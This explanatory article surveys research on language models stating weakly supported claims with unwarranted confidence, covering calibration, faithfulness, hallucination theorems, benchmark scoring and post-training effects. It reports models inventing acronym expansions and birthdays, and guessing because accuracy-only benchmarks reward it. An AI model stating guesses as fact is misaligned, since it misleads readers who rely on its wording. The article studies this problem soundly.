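# Confident presentation of weakly supported claims by language models

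## What it means for a text to sound more certain than its evidence

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to write biographies, histories and research reports. The text they produce tends to sound equally confident throughout. A date confirmed by a dozen archives and a date with almost no evidence can appear in consecutive sentences with the same wording, and a reader new to the subject cannot tell which is well supported.

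The paragraph below is invented, and so are the people, places and documents in it.

> Thora Vestergren joined the coastal survey office in 1894. She had learned surveying from an uncle. In 1904 she published her depth chart of Norrvik Sound. She probably left the office over a dispute about pay. Engineers later used her charts to rebuild the quay at Norrvik, according to the harbour board's annual report for 1911.

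Suppose that a model wrote it. Each sentence makes one *claim*, meaning a single statement that someone can check by itself, and the five claims have very different standing. The office's staff register lists Vestergren under 1894. No source that a checker could reach mentions who taught her; the uncle is a guess, and it happens to be true. The chart came out in 1907, as its title page shows, so 1904 is false. A colleague's memoir describes a quarrel over salary in the month she left, which is some evidence about her motive but not proof, and "probably" suits it. The harbour board's report exists and describes the new quay, yet it contains no mention of Vestergren or her charts. (The contractor does credit her charts in a letter held by the same archive. The claim has a source, just not the one the sentence names.)

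Four of the five claims read equally sure, and only the pay dispute comes with a warning.

A text's *expressed certainty* about a claim is how sure it sounds, whether it uses a number, a hedge or plain assertion. An *epistemic marker* is a word or phrase that signals certainty or doubt, such as "probably", and a hedge is a marker of doubt. Researchers need a numerical measure of expressed certainty to compare it with anything else. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed *decisiveness*, the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. The flat sentences about Vestergren might score 0.95 and the claim about the pay dispute 0.7.

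A score of 0.95 can be too high only relative to something else. Researchers have compared such scores with the truth, the model's own confidence, the available sources, and what readers end up believing. The table shows the first three comparisons for the example, with invented figures.

| Claim | Decisiveness | True? | Repeated answers that agree | Sources within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the office in 1894 | 0.95 | Yes | 20 of 20 | Register confirms it |
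| Learned from an uncle | 0.95 | Yes | 6 of 20 | None |
| Published the chart in 1904 | 0.95 | No | 19 of 20 | Title page contradicts it |
| Left over pay | 0.7 | Yes | 14 of 20 | One memoir suggests it |
| Engineers used her charts | 0.95 | Yes | 19 of 20 | Letter confirms it; cited report does not |

### Against the truth

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and how often claims are right, so 80% of the claims given 80% confidence should be right. Three of the four flat claims about Vestergren are true, which is 75% against an expressed 95%, but calibration is a property of a large set of claims, never of a single one, and four are far too few to judge it. Calibration also doesn't measure *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes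 a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors because they are all the same.

In practice, comparing confidence with truth also leaves out the claims with the least support, because sources can't settle whether they are true. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes a small audit of biographies in which every claim has a *verbalized confidence*, the confidence a model reports when asked. Of 100 claims, sources supported 83, contradicted five, and gave insufficient evidence either way for the other 12. Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, a worryingly small drop, though five claims are too few for a precise estimate. Those averages exclude the 12 undecided claims, and the claim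 about Vestergren's uncle would be one of them.

### Against the model's own confidence

A model's *intrinsic confidence* is the level of certainty indicated by its behaviour. Yona, Aharoni and Geva estimated it by asking the model the same question 20 more times, having another model judge whether each new answer contradicted the original, and calculating the share that did not. *Faithfulness* is how closely the certainty expressed in a claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the claim is true.

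This comparison reverses the verdicts. The model gives 1904 for the chart in 19 of 20 runs, so the flat wording is faithful even though the date is wrong. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such cases "honest mistakes". The flat sentence about the uncle is true but unfaithful, because he appears in only six runs, and the rest give a father, a night school or a ship's captain.

A false date can pass a standard that only compares a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues argued in 2024 that calibration requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, which is hardest in the cases where a hedge would matter, while its intrinsic confidence is in principle always available to it. They also imagined a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. If it hedged those claims to match their real chance of being true, its wording would misrepresent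 its own confidence. The argument is sound but limited, since someone who needs the date of a chart gains little from learning that the model would repeat the mistake.

Nor is intrinsic confidence a single reading off a dial. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before an answer. On a set of very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B had a mean intrinsic confidence of 0.82, 0.70 or 0.61, depending on the estimator. Its mean decisiveness was 0.55 and it answered 11% of the questions correctly. By the model's own confidence the wording was too timid; by the results it was much too bold. (The accuracy refers to final answers and the other figures to steps along the way, so the gap is an illustration and not a calibration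 score. Reasoning traces are not biographies either.)

A model's confidence comes from how its developers trained it. In *pretraining*, they train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Post-training* covers the later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of the model's answers shape what it produces. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe correcting errors left over from pretraining as one aim of these stages.

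### Against the sources

*Evidential support* is what a source available to the checker establishes about a claim, as distinct from whether the claim is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test that a person can carry out. A statement s passes for a passage P if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s". They deliberately left factuality out of the test. If the staff register gave 1894 and was wrong, a claim of 1894 would still pass, because the register's quality is assessed separately.

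There is no P to put into the sentence for the uncle. The contractor's letter about the quay passes the test, but the harbour board's 1911 report fails it. The claim about the quay therefore has evidential support but no *citation support*, a narrower term for whether the source attached to a claim supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on systems that retrieve documents before they answer, defines a citation as a link from a statement to a document that supports it. By that definition, the reference to the 1911 report is not a citation, though it looks like one.

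The claim about the uncle shows why this subject is broader than *hallucination*, which usually means a plausible false statement produced by a model. (Usage varies. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues uses the word only for errors stated without qualification, so an error with a suitable hedge does not count.) The claim about the uncle contains nothing false, but it is overconfident because it is stated with more certainty than anything available to the writer or reader would justify.

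In *Hedged Assertion*, the philosophers of language Benton and van Elswyk (2020) start from the observation that a plain declarative sentence commits the speaker to the world being as stated, and that adding "I think" weakens the commitment. They see a strong case, though not a consensus, for the view that one should assert something outright only if one knows it. Part of the evidence is that "She learned from an uncle, I believe, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, but without "I believe" the second half seems to take back the first. On this view, a lucky guess stated without a hedge is improper even if it is true, because the speaker did not know it.

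Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, sets the standard higher, at certainty, and others set it lower, at reasonable belief or at truth alone. The dispute matters little here, because knowledge, certainty and reasonable belief all rule out the uncle, given that nothing supports him over the night school. Only the truth standard could allow him, and a reader cannot use it, because a system that states 6-in-20 guesses flatly will be right some of the time and its wording gives no clue as to when.

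*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of certainty in scholarly writing: *epistemic certainty*, the extent to which evidence supports a claim; *linguistic certainty*, the strength of the wording; and *social certainty*, the extent to which other researchers accept the claim. Social certainty can change for social reasons even when the evidence stays the same, so what an audience believes should be measured separately.

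### Against what readers come to believe

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibrated language by the forecasts readers make after reading it. Someone asks a model for a long text, reads it, and later assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's language is calibrated if those probabilities are, so that answers to which readers give a 40% chance are right 40% of the time. In the paper's example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model and then judges which condition the patient has before choosing a treatment.

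Someone who dates the chart after reading the Vestergren paragraph will probably assign nearly all the probability to 1904. Acting on that belief would be *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. But Band and colleagues define their property relative to a particular reader, so the result varies between readers. A maritime historian who has handled the 1907 chart will ignore the sentence. A reader who habitually discounts everything a chatbot writes might arrive at a sensible 60% despite the overconfident wording. The text is no better in either case, so a test on readers can complement a check against sources but cannot replace it.

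### Why continuous prose is harder than question answering

Most research on confidence uses short questions with one right answer. If the question is when Norrvik Sound got its depth chart, there is one claim, one confidence score and one date to compare it with. A biography makes many claims, which can differ in confidence and have to be checked against different facts.

A text can contain many claims, and an average over them hides the differences between them. *LitCab* (2023) gives the example of a request to summarize the events of the Second World War. A single confidence score would be unsuitable because the answer mixes many facts, and each needs its own estimate. The claims also depend on one another for their meaning. "She had learned surveying from an uncle" can't be checked until someone replaces "she" with a name. Rashkin and colleagues give a further example about the musician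 George Harrison. "He was 25 years old" is incomplete, and so is "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it doesn't say when. The statement can be checked only if it specifies that he was 25 when his first solo album was released.

A paragraph also has no answer key, so a checker has to find out separately what the sources establish about each claim, and for some claims finds nothing. Researchers often avoid this difficulty. Kalai and colleagues note that responses with several vague claims complicate the measurement of hallucination, and they work with an abstract set of errors instead. The 2026 paper by Yona, Geva and Matias excludes long-form text. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but findings from short answers need further testing before anyone applies them to research reports.

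Readers take an English sentence with no marker of uncertainty as a full-strength assertion. In 2024 Yona and colleagues put factual questions to GPT and Gemini models of the time without asking for hedges. The answers contained no expressions of uncertainty, even when a model's repeated answers to the same question disagreed. Human writers also tend to sound confident. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific claims, reports that confident language dominates and signs of uncertainty are uncommon. The more a claim overstates its evidence, the more it uses words like "guaranteed" and "completely". The plain sentences about Vestergren contain no such words, so a search for boastful vocabulary would miss both the false date and the guess.

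A writer can respond to doubt with *abstention*, which means declining to answer or leaving the doubtful claim out. In a question-answering test, abstention is visible because the grader records that the model declined. In a biography, omitting the uncle leaves no visible gap, and readers can't tell whether the model left him out because of caution or lack of space. Band and colleagues point out that abstention also gives the reader neither the plausible claim nor its likelihood. "She may have learned surveying from a relative" would tell the reader more than silence, provided that some evidence supports even that.

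### Who needs the measurement, and the order of the work

Developers of models need to compare how certain a text sounds with its evidence to find out whether a change in training has altered what the model gets right or only how it sounds. They can make all the relevant comparisons because they can rerun the model freely and examine its internals. Evaluators outside the company may have only the finished answers and any others they get by asking again. A publisher deciding whether to print a biography usually has only the text and a library. The check against sources matters most there, because an editor has to catch factual errors whether or not the model's wording matched its internal confidence. Researchers who study users need the remaining comparison, which tests how people read the text.

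The work must be done in order because each step uses the output of the one before. Researchers first split the text into claims and check the support for each. They then score how certain the text sounds and how certain the model is, compute calibration from those scores, and test what readers come to believe. They try to close the gap only after these steps, and then measure again.

Grading errors can make a model look overconfident by counting its confident, correct answers as wrong. In the question-answering part of *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, strict matching against the answer key marked "Hazell" wrong because the key had "James Hazell". For the tennis player Jimmy Connors, the key itself was wrong, listing ten Grand Slam titles where the model had correctly given eight. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for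 DeepSeek and three for Sonnet, and made both models' calibration look substantially better.

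## Why models state thinly supported claims with confidence

Some apparent overconfidence comes from bad grading, but much of it is real. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. DeepSeek's answer was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude's described an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. ChatGPT's noted that the letters can have several meanings, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. All three meanings are wrong (PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain), and none of the answers included "I don't know". A reader could not tell from ChatGPT's caveat about multiple meanings that its expansion was invented.

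The models gave these answers from what they had retained from training, without searching the web. Pretraining leaves gaps in their knowledge of facts that rarely appear in the training data. Developers then grade models in ways that favour guessing, and post-training tends to make models more confident in their guesses.

### Why error-free training data still leads to errors

False statements in the training data can lead a model to produce false output, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. Their proof uses the model to classify texts as valid or invalid, then shows that a model that does this poorly must also generate errors.

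The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest false. "I don't know" counts as valid. The judge faces a test in which half the items come from the same error-free body of text as the training data, and the other half are false texts picked at random. The verdict on each item depends on the probability with which the language model would generate it. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "false". The share of wrong verdicts is the misclassification rate, and the theorem is:

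> error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid texts, so the first correction is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, compares two shares: how often the model generates texts that are above the threshold, and how often those same texts occur in the error-free body of text.

Suppose that someone's birthday is missing from the training data, and that the wider body of text always gives a date when the birthday comes up. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information about the birthday would give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as false, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. No reply has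 a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the floor on the error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

The factor of two comes from how the test divides its items. The false dates share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/728 of it. The judge wrongly accepts any false date that the model generates with a probability above 1/364. Each such date adds 1/728 to the judge's error rate and more than 1/364, over twice as much, to the model's. The judge can also err by rejecting valid texts, as in the birthday example. If δ is small, the model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the original text does. Little of that probability can go to valid texts, because each gets at most 1/364, so the rest goes to false ones.

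Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This calibration concerns the probability of generating a text, not how confident the wording sounds to a reader. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two shares that δ compares differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions.

A model that replies "I don't know" every time makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the original text never contains that reply, so δ becomes 1 and the lower bound on errors falls below zero, where it has no effect. The theorem shows that a model cannot match the statistics of its source text, lack a fact and still avoid errors about it, but a deployed model does not have to match those statistics.

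### Facts that appear only once

Another theorem estimates how often a model will get arbitrary facts wrong. These are facts, such as birthdays, that no one could work out from a pattern. The estimate depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If the training data states birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. A model fresh from pretraining should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

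The model could memorize the dates of all 200,000 people mentioned once, so its errors need not fall on them. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements so far concerned people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of the next batch will probably concern people not yet seen. The model has no information about those people's dates. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues explain that the model's output cannot depend on a date it never saw, so one might as well imagine that somebody draws the date after training has finished.

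The full bound subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: 2/364 for birthdays, δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. If δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 8% with a million birthday statements and about 19% with a billion, so the floor is near 20% only when the training set is very large. The floor is also close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every date it has seen, abstains as often as the source text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate.

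For simplicity, the proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way, that the answers are independent of one another, and that test questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect real training data, which contains errors and many phrasings, to make the problem worse. An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or abstention. Kalai and colleagues also cite later experiments that largely support the link between the singleton rate and hallucination.

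An evaluator can judge how suspicious to be of a claim by considering how often its content would have appeared in print. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times. A date of death from a single obituary or a decision in the minutes of a town meeting deserves much more suspicion. References to books and articles are an exception. Authors and publishers repeat them across web pages and reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause, rather than rarity, is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A reference is therefore worth checking even if it appears often in the training data.

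A deployed model can avoid hallucinating, although the title of the 2023 paper makes the problem sound unavoidable. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The post is about research by four people, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI. Permission to abstain is not enough, though. In the 2025 preprint of the same name, the researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

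### Why accuracy scores reward a guess

Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of marking, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Such marking also gives no credit for an honest hedge or for leaving out a dubious detail.

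Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and declined the remaining 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. The more accurate model, o4-mini, made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric could still give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, for failing to help the user, and a fair answer with some hallucinations a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in existing tests, because adding another hallucination test would not change much if all the prominent benchmarks still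 rewarded guessing.

Simple arithmetic shows that guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer. It is less clear how much of the guessing in current models results from this incentive, because the paper shows what the scores reward but does not measure how developers responded. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes release a model that often declines to answer, even if this lowers its accuracy.

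### What post-training does to confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the language model will become more confident whether or not it is right. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), found that reward models often favoured high-confidence responses regardless of correctness.

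Studies had reported since 2022 that post-training damages calibration, but they tested the tuned models only in chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. The format itself might have caused the damage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tested six recent open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families in three conditions: before instruction tuning, after tuning but without the chat format, and after tuning with it. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy once answers are grouped by confidence.

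The average error was 0.062 before tuning, 0.193 after it, and 0.220 with the chat format added. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the chat format raised it by another 1.1. The increase in error varied widely between models. With both tuning and the chat format, error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma.

When the researchers asked the models to report their confidence in each of the four options in turn as a percentage, the average calibration error also rose, from 0.39 in the untuned models to 0.61 in the tuned ones with the chat format.

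They then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depended on who appeared to have given it. They put the same answer to the same question in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's, and had the model rate how likely it was to be correct. Ratings were higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, on average by 18 points for percentages and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the difference in percentages was only 1.5 points. The researchers did this with all four answer options, so most of the answers that were rated higher because of their position were wrong.

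In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 short factual questions to five pairs of models, each with a base version and an instruction-tuned one. They counted the wrong answers to which the model gave an average word probability of 0.95 or more. Base models made between 38 and 104 such errors and tuned models between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Tuned models also gave more correct answers at that level, but for Mistral-7B, the share of these high-probability answers that were wrong rose from about 4% in the base version to 25% in the tuned one.

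The exact multiples may be unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists 1,768 near-certain errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B, and another lists 924. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights rather than the chat format, but their own counts don't support this. The tuned LLaMA-3-8B made 637 near-certain errors with the chat format and 108 without it, compared with 18 for the base model, so most of that increase came from the format. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse, with most of the increase coming from the weights. In both experiments, the tuned weights alone raised confidence, and how much the format adds seems to depend on the task and the model.

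Huang and colleagues also found that errors made with near certainty were most common for moderately obscure subjects, those with between ten and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. Asking again often failed to expose these errors, since ten new attempts reproduced the same false answer in 68% of cases. A score based on agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong fairly well in base models, with an AUROC of 0.78 (the chance that a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one). In tuned models it fell to 0.51, about the same as chance. A model can therefore repeat an invented date in a biography as consistently as a real one.

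Preference training can make a model more confident in its errors. Huang and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The training objective keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two, however wide it already is, even when the model has no knowledge that bears on either answer. In Mistral-7B, the number of near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass of training to 2,409 after the eighth, then fell to 2,137 after the tenth. Ten passes are a stress test, and Qwen3-8B showed no such runaway growth, so the mechanism is real but does not affect every model this way. Capping the gap reduced the errors.

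Reinforcement learning similarly narrows a model's outputs. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), training against a reward model steadily reduced the spread of possible outputs compared with the version trained only on example answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration, but it cites mixed results for reasoning models. One study found more overconfidence with deeper reasoning, and another found that slow thinking could improve calibration.

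Strong evidence shows that post-training inflates probabilities and self-ratings in open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the evidence about its effect on wording is weaker. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured multiple-choice probabilities and ratings, and Huang and colleagues measured the probability of short answers. A preference for confident answers would explain why models leave out hedges, but neither experiment scored how certain a paragraph sounds.

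### What researchers have found inside the models

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that raise the confidence a model states when its answer is wrong. They tested two models with about three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three sets of questions. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

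The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the right one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and compared the model's internal activity in the two versions. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards high ratings such as 85 over low ones such as 15, and selected the cases in which that leaning dropped sharply after the swap. Then they traced which connections accounted for the difference. The 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced roughly 70% of the effect or more, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Most of the responsible components were in the middle and late layers.

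Confidence fell when the answer became right, and a control experiment on the Qwen model suggests why. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", but the right answer is "politician". The researchers also tried replacing "architect" with another wrong occupation ("priest") and with an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across the questions, all three replacements reduced the leaning towards high ratings by similar amounts: 8.5 points for the right answer, 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model has already answered, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

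In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B contain information about their own accuracy that their confidence ratings do not reflect. They sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts this share from the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. In the base Qwen model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would report.

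Each probe picks out a direction in the space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align: 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. In the base Qwen model, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly at right angles, so the signals are close to unrelated. Zhao and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by a different method, finding little overlap between the components that set the confidence rating and those that retrieve the fact.

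The prompt also affected the cosine. Miao and Ungar calculated the directions a second way, as the difference between average internal states in high and low cases. The cosine then reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution together. They call this "reasoning contamination", but in the prompt they print, the rating comes before the solution, so the model's written working could not have affected the rating.

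Both teams tested whether changing the signal would change the ratings. They used *steering*, which adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the model's internal state while it runs. Zhao and colleagues subtracted a fixed overconfidence direction from ten components. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to answer each question correctly, then steered a separate confidence rating towards that estimate. The table gives expected calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1. For each model from Zhao and colleagues, it gives the result at the best steering strength shown.

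| Study | Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | PopQA (short facts) | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| Miao and Ungar | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH (mathematics) | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Miao and Ungar | Mistral-7B | MATH | 0.351 | 0.033 |
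| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The large improvements support the claim that these signals cause the ratings rather than just accompany them. Steering is less impressive as a practical fix. On MMLU, it reduced the smaller Qwen model's calibration error only from 0.281 to 0.188. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts reported confidence into observed accuracy without changing the model. Platt scaling gave a lower calibration error than steering in all four comparisons. Calibration error can also fall if every rating moves towards the average accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues do not report a separate measure of how well the ratings distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

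Miao and Ungar attribute the problem to a failure to read out information the model already contains, rather than a lack of knowledge. Their evidence supports a weaker claim. The accuracy probe explained at most about 55% of the variation on new questions, so the internal signal is useful but incomplete. The signal can also indicate a likely error without containing the right answer. Errors made with near certainty may be the hardest to catch. When Huang and colleagues looked only at answers above 0.95 in Mistral-7B, right and wrong answers developed almost identically through the layers, with no early sign of error. They used a different method and a much narrower set of answers, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But a probe that works on average might still miss an invented date that the model repeats every time.

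Both steering studies used questions with checkable answers and models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The steering changed a number that the model gives when asked. It is not yet known whether the same directions control the choice between "she left over pay" and "she probably left over pay".

### What a story adds

The experiments so far used short questions, so applying their results to biographies and histories is partly inference. The definition of an error, however, applies directly to longer texts, because Kalai and colleagues count any text that contains a falsehood as an error. Under that definition, a biography that makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has only a 36% chance of being free of error.

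Models probably also make more claims with little support when they write narrative. Like someone taking a test, a biographer is expected to answer certain questions, such as when Thora Vestergren joined the survey office, who taught her and why she left. A register may record when she joined, but her teacher or her motive might appear in a single letter or nowhere at all. By the argument about singletons, these are the facts a pretrained model is most likely to lack, and admitting that "nothing is known about her training" would interrupt a smooth life story. A model may also invent links between events. If she quarrelled over salary in the month she left, it may present the quarrel as her reason for leaving only because readers expect a reason. This explanation fits what is known about pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues did not compare narrative with other kinds of text.

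Errors can also build on earlier errors. A model generates each word from all the words before it, including its own, and an unhedged guess in that text looks the same as a well-supported fact. Huang and colleagues found that the first piece of a name largely determines the rest, so once a model starts on the wrong name, it carries on to the end. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model gives a completed answer more credence when it appears in the assistant's part of the conversation. Neither study tracked a mistake from one sentence of a biography to the next.

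It is reasonable to infer that the same thing happens over longer stretches. If a model has written that Vestergren published her chart in 1904, when the true date is 1907, a later sentence might add that the chart appeared ten years after she joined the office, or that its success allowed her to leave the following year. The first addition is false because the subtraction, though correct, starts from the wrong date. The second contains a new date and a new motive, both based on the original guess. An evaluator who marks three errors should record that they have one source, and should not treat the agreement between the sentences as evidence for any of them.

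A direct test would use the substitution method of Zhao and colleagues. The researcher would change 1904 to 1907 in the unfinished draft, have the model continue it many times, and compare the later dates and motives with those that follow the original. Another version with "perhaps in 1904" would show whether later sentences are also hedged.

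## Splitting a text into claims and checking the support for each

An evaluator who suspects that one wrong date has caused several errors in a biography needs to list the biography's claims and judge each one. The evaluator chooses what to ask the model, splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops statements that no evidence could settle, and searches for evidence on the rest. Small choices at each step can change the final score a lot.

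### Choosing what to ask

Results depend heavily on how well known the subjects are. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Testing only celebrities would have made ChatGPT look dependable, so an evaluator should include both well-documented and obscure subjects and report the results for each group separately.

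Everyone in that test had a Wikipedia page. Questions that no source answers, such as who taught Thora Vestergren, are also worth asking. The right response to them is that nothing is known. The evaluator has to search first to confirm that no answer is recorded, and should mix these questions with ordinary ones.

Running the same prompts with web search off and then on helps distinguish between what a model retained from training and how it uses documents. Search helps less than one might expect. PerplexityAI, the only one of the three systems with a search engine, scored 71.5% against ChatGPT's 58.3%, even though it could have copied the relevant Wikipedia article. Its score fell by half for the rarest people.

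Evaluations should report refusals separately because FActScore averages only over the answers a model gives, so declining the hard cases can raise the score. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined 0.5%. Companies also change these products without notice, so the record should include the date, the model version and whether search was on.

### Splitting the Vestergren paragraph

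Sentences are too large a unit for checking support. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The paragraph about Vestergren is simpler, with one main claim per sentence, but it still contains nine claims.

| Claim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thora Vestergren worked at the coastal survey office | Supported | Staff register |
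| Thora Vestergren joined the coastal survey office in 1894 | Supported | Staff register |
| Thora Vestergren learned surveying from an uncle | Not found | No source on her training |
| Thora Vestergren published a depth chart of Norrvik Sound | Supported | Title page of the chart |
| Thora Vestergren published her depth chart of Norrvik Sound in 1904 | Contradicted | Title page gives 1907 |
| Thora Vestergren left the coastal survey office | Supported | Colleague's memoir |
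| Thora Vestergren probably left the coastal survey office over a dispute about pay | Supported | Memoir describes a quarrel over salary that month |
| Engineers rebuilt the quay at Norrvik | Supported | Harbour board's report for 1911 |
| Engineers used Thora Vestergren's charts to rebuild the quay at Norrvik | Supported | Contractor's letter |

Seven of the nine claims have support, or 78%. Counting each sentence as one claim gives three supported claims out of five, or 60%. The text and the evidence are the same, but the finer split counts four easy facts separately: that she worked at the office, published a chart and later left, and that engineers rebuilt the quay.

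The split replaces "she" and "the office" with full names. It also leaves out "according to the harbour board's annual report for 1911", because citations need a separate check.

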